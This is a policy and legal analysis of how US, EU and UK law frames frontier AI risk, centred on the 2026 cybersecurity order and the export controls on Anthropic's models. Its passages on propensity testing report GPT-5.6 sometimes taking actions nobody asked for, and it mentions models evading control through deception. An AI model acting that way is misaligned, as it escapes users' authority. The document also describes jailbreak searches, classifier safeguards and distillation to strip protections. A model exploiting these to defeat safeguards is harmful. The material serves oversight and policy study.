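# How the legal frame chosen for frontier AI risk decides which agencies can act and with what tools

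## What a legal frame is and why frontier AI falls under several

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capabilities. Such models can write software, carry out research and work on long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help a person break into a computer network or design a dangerous virus. Governments in the US, the UK and the EU have differed over what kind of problem this is, and officials and lawmakers have at various times treated it as a matter of cybersecurity, national security, consumer protection, critical infrastructure or product safety.

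Each of these is a legal frame, the legal category under which a government handles a risk. The choice of frame matters because a government department can do only what some law lets it do, and different laws apply to different categories. If officials treat a model with strong hacking abilities as a sensitive export, an office in the US Commerce Department can stop the developer from giving foreigners access to it. If they treat the same model as an unsafe product, that office has no role, and it is not obvious who in the US would take its place.

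### Where an agency's powers come from

Congress creates American agencies by statute, and they hold only the powers that statutes give them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). They have no general authority to protect the public. If Congress gives a power to one officer, other officers cannot use it, and the President cannot move a bureau's statutory duties to another Cabinet department without an act of Congress. If Congress gives a power to the President personally, however, the President can delegate it to a subordinate and later reassign it.

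Department heads set up many internal offices under a general "housekeeping" law, without a separate statute for each, but those offices can use only the powers the department already has. This matters for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models from inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's founding statute lets it set standards and seek voluntary commitments from industry. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, that the statute gives NIST no power to enforce those standards or penalise anyone.

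For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine (named after a 1984 case), a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, including how much power it gives the agency. They still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Where the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, judges only enforce the limits of that discretion and check that the agency's decision was reasoned. An agency with a broadly worded statute is therefore much safer in court than one that stretches a narrow statute to cover a new technology.

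A second line of cases, the major questions doctrine, makes it even harder for agencies to stretch a statute. When an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies from coal to other energy sources. How far the doctrine extends into emergencies and foreign affairs is unsettled. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a 1977 emergency statute, which lets the President "regulate" imports, does not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and those three saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The ruling left intact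 the power to prohibit exports, which the same clause grants explicitly.

Mark and Scher concluded from these cases, in September 2025, that no existing agency could restrict frontier models "upstream", meaning before anyone puts them to a particular use. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate AI in medical devices, but neither can regulate a model's general capabilities. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had instead used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, to make developers report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mark and Scher thought the Act a weak foundation for restricting releases, since Congress meant it to increase the supply of critical goods and a release restriction does the opposite. Nobody tested this argument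 in court before President Trump revoked the order.

A later work, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), similarly concludes that American law reaches a model where a sectoral regulator already has authority over the product containing it. Both assessments are hard to reconcile with the events of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a US developer, to withdraw two models. The government could act on the models themselves, but only if officials were willing to describe access to a model as an export.

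The EU starts from a similar principle. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, among the treaty's *Common Provisions*, the Union may act only within the competences that its member states have conferred on it, and all others stay with them. Article 4(2), in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could hardly have written a national security law for frontier models. Its AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. The Council of the EU relied on the same article for its 2026 text amending the Act, and listed the working of the internal market first among the Act's aims, which also include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental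 rights.

That origin helps explain whom the law covers. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes rules for anyone, inside or outside the EU, who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market. *Recital 24*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems sold or used for military, defence or national security purposes. But Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply even if the purpose is national security. A member state that ordered a developer to hand over a model for security testing might therefore still have to defend the order before the EU's Court of Justice.

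British practice is looser because, although Parliament can give a regulator statutory powers, ministers can also set up a body inside a department without an act of Parliament. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, began that way. Such a body can ask a company for access to a model but cannot compel it. The government's broader AI policy has similarly relied on non-statutory measures. In 2023 it published cross-sector principles on AI for existing regulators to apply within their own remits, and chose not to put them on a statutory footing at first, according to *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025).

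### Five frames for one danger

If a criminal used a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and shut the hospital down, all five frames would fit the event.

Under cybersecurity law, the harmful event is an intrusion into a computer system, and the hacker causes the harm. The usual remedies are to find flaws early, share information about them and fix them. Tests of a model's hacking ability fit naturally in this frame.

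National security law protects the state against foreign powers and other hostile actors. Its statutes tend to give the executive wide discretion, considerable secrecy, and control over exports, military purchasing and classified information. The hospital attack would fall under this frame if a hostile state were behind it, or if officials feared that one could copy the method.

Consumer protection law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices toward buyers. Under this frame, the suspected wrongdoer is the company that sold the model, and what it told its customers is important evidence. Federal agencies have mostly applied the frame to particular uses of AI. In 2022 and 2023, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars on the notices lenders must give people they turn down with the help of complex models. The bureau rescinded the circulars in May 2025.

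Critical infrastructure law covers services that a society cannot do without, such as power, water, banking and hospitals, and places most duties on their operators. If an AI model disrupted a hospital's services, the hospital would have to show that it had prepared for disruption and reported it, while the model's developer might have no duties under this law.

The EU's frame for AI is product safety. A company must make sure a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and must keep it compliant afterwards. US law takes this approach to medical devices, so the FDA would have authority if the flaw were in a scanner that relied on AI. The AI Act extends the approach to general-purpose models themselves, whatever product they end up in.

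### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Much of the legal argument of 2026 concerns two closely related models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because, in its view, the model was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had done nearly all of this without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting remotely. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five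 million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic gave defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The company chose both the policy and the recipients while discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

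Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this reversal with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the public version, Fable 5, and the restricted version, Mythos 5, as one underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass these to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless questions, though they step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to the existing Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

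The withdrawal came three days after that launch. Anthropic later restored both models and kept the division in who can use them. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026).

### Threat models and the tests that go with them

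A threat model is an account of who or what causes the harm, by what route, and to whom. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model. Loss of control is harm caused by a model acting outside what its developer or user authorised. Anthropic's June announcement devotes most of its safety discussion to "uplift", the help that a malicious person could get only from the model, and a single paragraph to the chance that the model itself might deceive or otherwise misbehave. A rival developer could also train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice known as distillation, and release the copy without safeguards, a threat that fits neither category well.

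Some legal frames fit these threats better than others. Cybersecurity law easily covers misuse, such as a person hacking with an AI tool, because the intruder is still human. It is harder to apply when a model breaks into a system on its own initiative, since there may be no human intruder.

Evidence about models comes from several kinds of test, and they answer different questions:

- A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, a result that the Brussels think tank CEPS cites in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).
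- A **safeguard test** measures whether someone can defeat a model's protections against misuse, usually with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would let a user work as if the safeguards were absent. They found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial period of testing.
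- A **propensity evaluation** measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving people or exceeding its permissions. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. (The same score also counted cooperation with a user's misuse, which is a rather different matter.)

A regulator's choice of legal test can decide which models a rule covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without its classifiers, Fable has all of Mythos's hacking ability, but with them it made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks. A rule based on the underlying model's abilities would therefore cover both, while a rule based only on the product as sold might cover only Mythos, at least until someone found a good enough jailbreak for Fable.

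### Five questions, and two explanations

The practical differences between frames come down to five questions.

1. Who may act?
2. Whom do the rules reach?
3. What may the agency demand or forbid?
4. What evidence counts?
5. Which threats are left out?

If an agency's powers depend mainly on the statute behind the frame, then the frame determines who can act and with what tools. The June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity offers some support for this. It sets up voluntary testing of models before release and relies on no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the order could not lawfully have done more, because the courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory licence without a statute behind it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the Commerce Department for asserting expansive authority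 over AI models that month, when the order had given it only a consultative role. But this is roughly what one would expect if powers follow statutes, because Commerce already had export controls and did not need the order.

Good evidence also supports the rival explanation, that expertise, staff and informal pressure matter more than formal powers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency shares responsibility for the new testing process, but the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. An agency that depleted can do little with a legal mandate. The Brennan Center also doubts that the Treasury, which the order seems to put in the lead, has the expertise for the job. In Europe, CEPS argues that the text of the AI Act already covers most of what the EU needs, but that the EU lacks a supervisor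 able to test offensive cyber abilities in-house. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, while AISI, which has no statutory basis, was testing the company's models.

Voluntary arrangements can also shift real control. Just Security suggests that leading developers may welcome deciding with the White House which "trusted partners" see a new model first, because this protects their position against smaller competitors. The Brennan Center expects that a company releasing a model against the government's wishes could face legal and financial retaliation, even under a voluntary arrangement.

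If the legal frame decides what an agency can achieve, an agency without a suitable statute should fail when a company refuses to cooperate, however good its experts are. If expertise and informal pressure matter more, companies should seldom refuse, and agencies with strong statutes but few specialists should achieve little. Informal pressure is hard to count wholly in favor of the second explanation, though, because some of its force comes from formal powers held in reserve. A polite request for early access carries more weight when it comes from a government that can also cut off a developer's foreign customers.

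## The US cybersecurity order that tests models for hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the US government's main attempt to handle frontier models as a cybersecurity problem. Much of it concerns ordinary defence, such as protecting government networks and hiring security specialists. In Section 3, Trump told officials to build a secret test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers would show the government their strongest models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up only three pages, and much of the later argument depends on its exact wording.

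### What section 3 provides

The Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary) and the Secretary of Homeland Security lead the work. The War Secretary acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, and the Homeland Security Secretary acts through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Trump gave them 60 days, until 1 August, and told them to consult officials including the National Cyber Director (who advises the President on cybersecurity), the President's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so on paper it had at most an advisory role.

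The lead officials first had to create a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA Director and others from the War Department. NIST is not on this shorter list.

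Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. But the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has crossed it, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the clause as having the NSA Director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. The Federation objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to give their own staff broad access to the most advanced models.

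The second task was a "voluntary framework" under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model before others do, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This is much the same idea as Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

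The order's 30 days run until the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly reports. The order therefore allows for a period when only the government has the model, then a period when selected partners also have it, and then general release. It caps the first period at 30 days but doesn't limit the second, so a developer could follow the order exactly and still wait months before selling the model to the public. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as the period before public release. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the order as asking companies to share previews before releasing models to the public, and Fortune (2026) wrote of 30 days before "broader release".

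Section 3 ends by stating that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This prevents officials from relying on section 3 to require a licence, but not from relying on another law. A White House official later cited it, too broadly, as a bar on mandatory licensing. Section 5 expressly preserves each department's existing statutory authority, so the Commerce Department kept its export powers, and it used them against Anthropic ten days after the order. A developer who felt coerced could not sue to enforce the section 3 clause, because section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

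The order treats the threat as a human outsider with a powerful tool. Its policy is to harden information systems against "external threats" and to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to do it.

### What the 2023 order had required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, covered a wider range of risks and made reporting a legal duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their own attempts to make the model do dangerous things. The interim reporting threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³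 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The order's definition of these models gave three examples of a serious risk. A model might make it much easier for a non-expert to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both have counted. Trump's order, at least in its public text, doesn't say whether models with such safeguards are covered.

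| | Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No named statute |
| Who acts | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and others |
| Which models | Interim threshold of 10²⁶ training operations | Classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Developer's duty | Report plans, security measures and test results | None, but may offer access for up to 30 days |
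| Main evidence | The developer's own tests | The government's classified benchmark |
| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |

One advantage of the newer order is that it tests what a model can do, whereas Biden's order relied on the amount of computation used in training. That amount is easy to count, and a company knows it in advance, but it is a crude guide to a model's abilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect when a model has become dangerous is a sturdier basis for review. The newer order is less predictable, however, because a developer cannot look up a classified threshold while planning its next model.

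Neither order gave anyone the power to block a release. Biden's compulsory scheme required only information. A developer did hold back a model, but under Trump's voluntary scheme.

Under voluntary agreements made in 2024, NIST also had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after public release. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, ran the agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public disclosure of test results. Because of the agreements, however, the government already had an office used to examining new models when it wanted to examine one from OpenAI in June 2026.

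### How OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser then asked the company to give it only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Altman that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

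On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had restricted access in response to the government's request. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the restriction as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

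OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Records that the government described in October fit Axios' account better. They include emails to AI developers, dated from 25 June onwards, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The description does not name the model, but the first date is one day before OpenAI's preview.

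In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while producing about a third as much text. In the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy.

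CAISI ran the government's tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released it to everyone two days later. A White House official disputed that the administration had given clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

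Altman's account is not easy to reconcile with that. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" during discussions with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before going ahead, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He also thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected it to go more smoothly next time.

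None of this followed section 3 closely. The classified benchmark was not due until August, and neither the NSA nor CISA is mentioned in these accounts. Apart from Bessent, the officials who did the visible work came from offices that the order only told the lead officials to consult. This supports the view that expertise counts for more than formal authority, since CAISI had people who could test the model and the Treasury presumably did not. But formal authority may also have mattered, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had just used export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had recent reason to take Lutnick seriously when he asked for approval from all relevant parts of the government.

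### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time but declined to publish it. Outside observers had expected to see it, because the order makes the benchmark and its threshold secret but does not classify the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites an official who said the government had no duty to share material with everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, and those not invited had to guess at its contents.

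Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Various officials, rather than one office, carry out the review. During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it, and logs their use in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release.

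These reports suggest a looser rule than the one in the order, which covers a model if it passes a measured threshold of hacking ability. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and adds that nothing in it should restrict such models after release. If the reports are accurate, a developer could take even a very capable model outside the scheme by publishing it openly. That is arguably the more dangerous way to release it, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies.

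Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from left and right had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. The secrecy also creates a problem for allies, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), because nobody outside the process knows whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain's AISI, which depends on developers' willingness to give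 it access.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, without disclosing a legal basis. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the release as only "very partly" revealing. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

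On 30 October the government refused that request too, withholding all 30 records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which describes each record without disclosing it. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are the messages to AI developers about trusted partners, which the government called confidential because it had derived the names from customer lists. The last is a draft executive order from 24 May, the only record the government identified as covering the scheme's legal authority. Officials withheld it as privileged legal and presidential advice.

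The government relied partly on a national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August the White House defended keeping the framework secret without claiming it was classified. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In law, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be forbidden. No rule makes it illegal to release a covered frontier model without the government's approval, so in that sense section 3 does not create licensing. As Just Security argued, the administration probably could not have created a licensing requirement by executive order anyway, because no statute authorises one. Critics accept most of this but say the effect is the same.

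The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology and light regulation, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited preview. The paper called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and complained above all that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar verdict from the left. It argues that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the export order against Anthropic shows other companies what could happen if they resist. The Center also worries about abuse, since a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or delay a company that competes with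 one the president's family has invested in.

The Center infers that OpenAI gave way because of the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Fear of the same treatment may well explain why OpenAI accepted a limit of about 20 approved customers, which was harsher than it had expected. But it cannot explain why OpenAI cooperated in the first place, because, according to Axios's source, the company had begun working with the government on the release before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's own reason was that this was the quickest way to a broad release, which implies that refusing would have delayed it.

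A refusal would be better evidence than any of these arguments. If a developer turned down a request, released its model and suffered no consequences, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. OpenAI did not refuse, and the GPT-5.6 release suggests that the White House is right about the law and the critics are closer to the truth about the effect. That effect was modest, since the public got the model 13 days after the preview began.

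A formal licensing system would also give developers some protection they now lack. A statute would normally set out criteria, and a company could challenge an unreasonable refusal in court. Under section 3, a company has no refusal to challenge because the government has officially made no decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

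The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. A realistic hacking test may also contain working attacks on software that people still use. There is also some case for keeping the trusted partners secret, since a list of organisations holding an unusually capable hacking tool would interest foreign intelligence services. These reasons do not obviously apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, what officials may do with a model, or what makes a company eligible to be a partner.

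The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to keep the tests secret while still having them checked. Research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned. They could assess models independently, and NIST could publish criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money. Time may be harder to find, since only 30 days are available.

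### What a test of hacking ability cannot show

A good classified cyber benchmark can provide important information about a model's hacking ability, but the result depends on how testers run it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, plots performance against the amount of reasoning the model does instead of giving one score. A model might score below the threshold with a small reasoning budget and above it with a large one, so the NSA has to choose how much reasoning to allow. OpenAI also cautions that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

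A capability score also doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips for an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Such safeguard tests could matter more to the public than the benchmark, since ordinary customers get the model with its protections on. Officials evidently cared about safeguards when they reviewed GPT-5.6, but under section 3 only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered.

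The order's clearest omission is biology. OpenAI treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. The government would presumably have looked at this model anyway because of its hacking ability, and nothing in the order stops officials from running biological tests during the 30 days. But a model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and its developer would have no reason under section 3 to show it to anyone. Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data to cover such cases.

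Loss of control is even harder to address under this frame. Besides its cyber tests, OpenAI ran propensity evaluations of GPT-5.6 on programming tasks. It found that the model rarely went beyond what the user intended, but was more likely to do so than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. A cyber benchmark would not detect this tendency, because two models with the same hacking score could differ greatly in how often they use those skills without permission. The order gives the NSA no reason to measure that difference.

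The timing of the review adds to the problem. Officials asked for versions close to the final product, which makes sense if the worry is what customers will do with it. But by then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks, and it may have had access to the company's code and computers. A model that exceeded its permissions then could do damage before the 30 days began.

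## The US export order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed the cybersecurity order, while officials were still drafting its voluntary framework, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The power came from export control law, which governs what may leave the United States and who may receive it. The main statute for technology with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

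### Eighteen days of export controls

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. According to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but he gave Anthropic no details of the problem.

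Under the regulations, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company incorporated abroad. The term covered a German student in Ohio and Anthropic's own researchers on work visas. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and a mistake could have brought penalties. That night it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

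Pressure to lift the order built quickly. By Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had written to the administration in support of Anthropic. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday, and talks continued daily.

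On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list held more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. That makes sense if the main concern was who the users were, since Commerce could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

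A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, so it is not neutral, but its complaint about the letter is fair, because the exact terms of the commitments remain secret and the letter contains no test for reimposing controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

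Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's own account of its promises. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and lend staff to the government's testers. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, supply computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework, but Anthropic now faced a specific threat if it stopped cooperating.

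### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS normally controls technology through a public list. Each item on the list has a classification number, and an exporter looks up the number and the destination to see whether a sale needs a licence. An "is informed" letter is a faster route, by which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. It works like this:

1. BIS decides that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, such as diversion to a foreign military.
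2. It writes to the company privately. The public learned the wording of Anthropic's letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.
3. The licence requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment period that normally precedes a federal rule. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains.
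4. The company can apply for a licence through an online portal. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS sends another letter changing or withdrawing it.

The three departments can therefore influence whether a company gets a licence, but not necessarily whether it needs one. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

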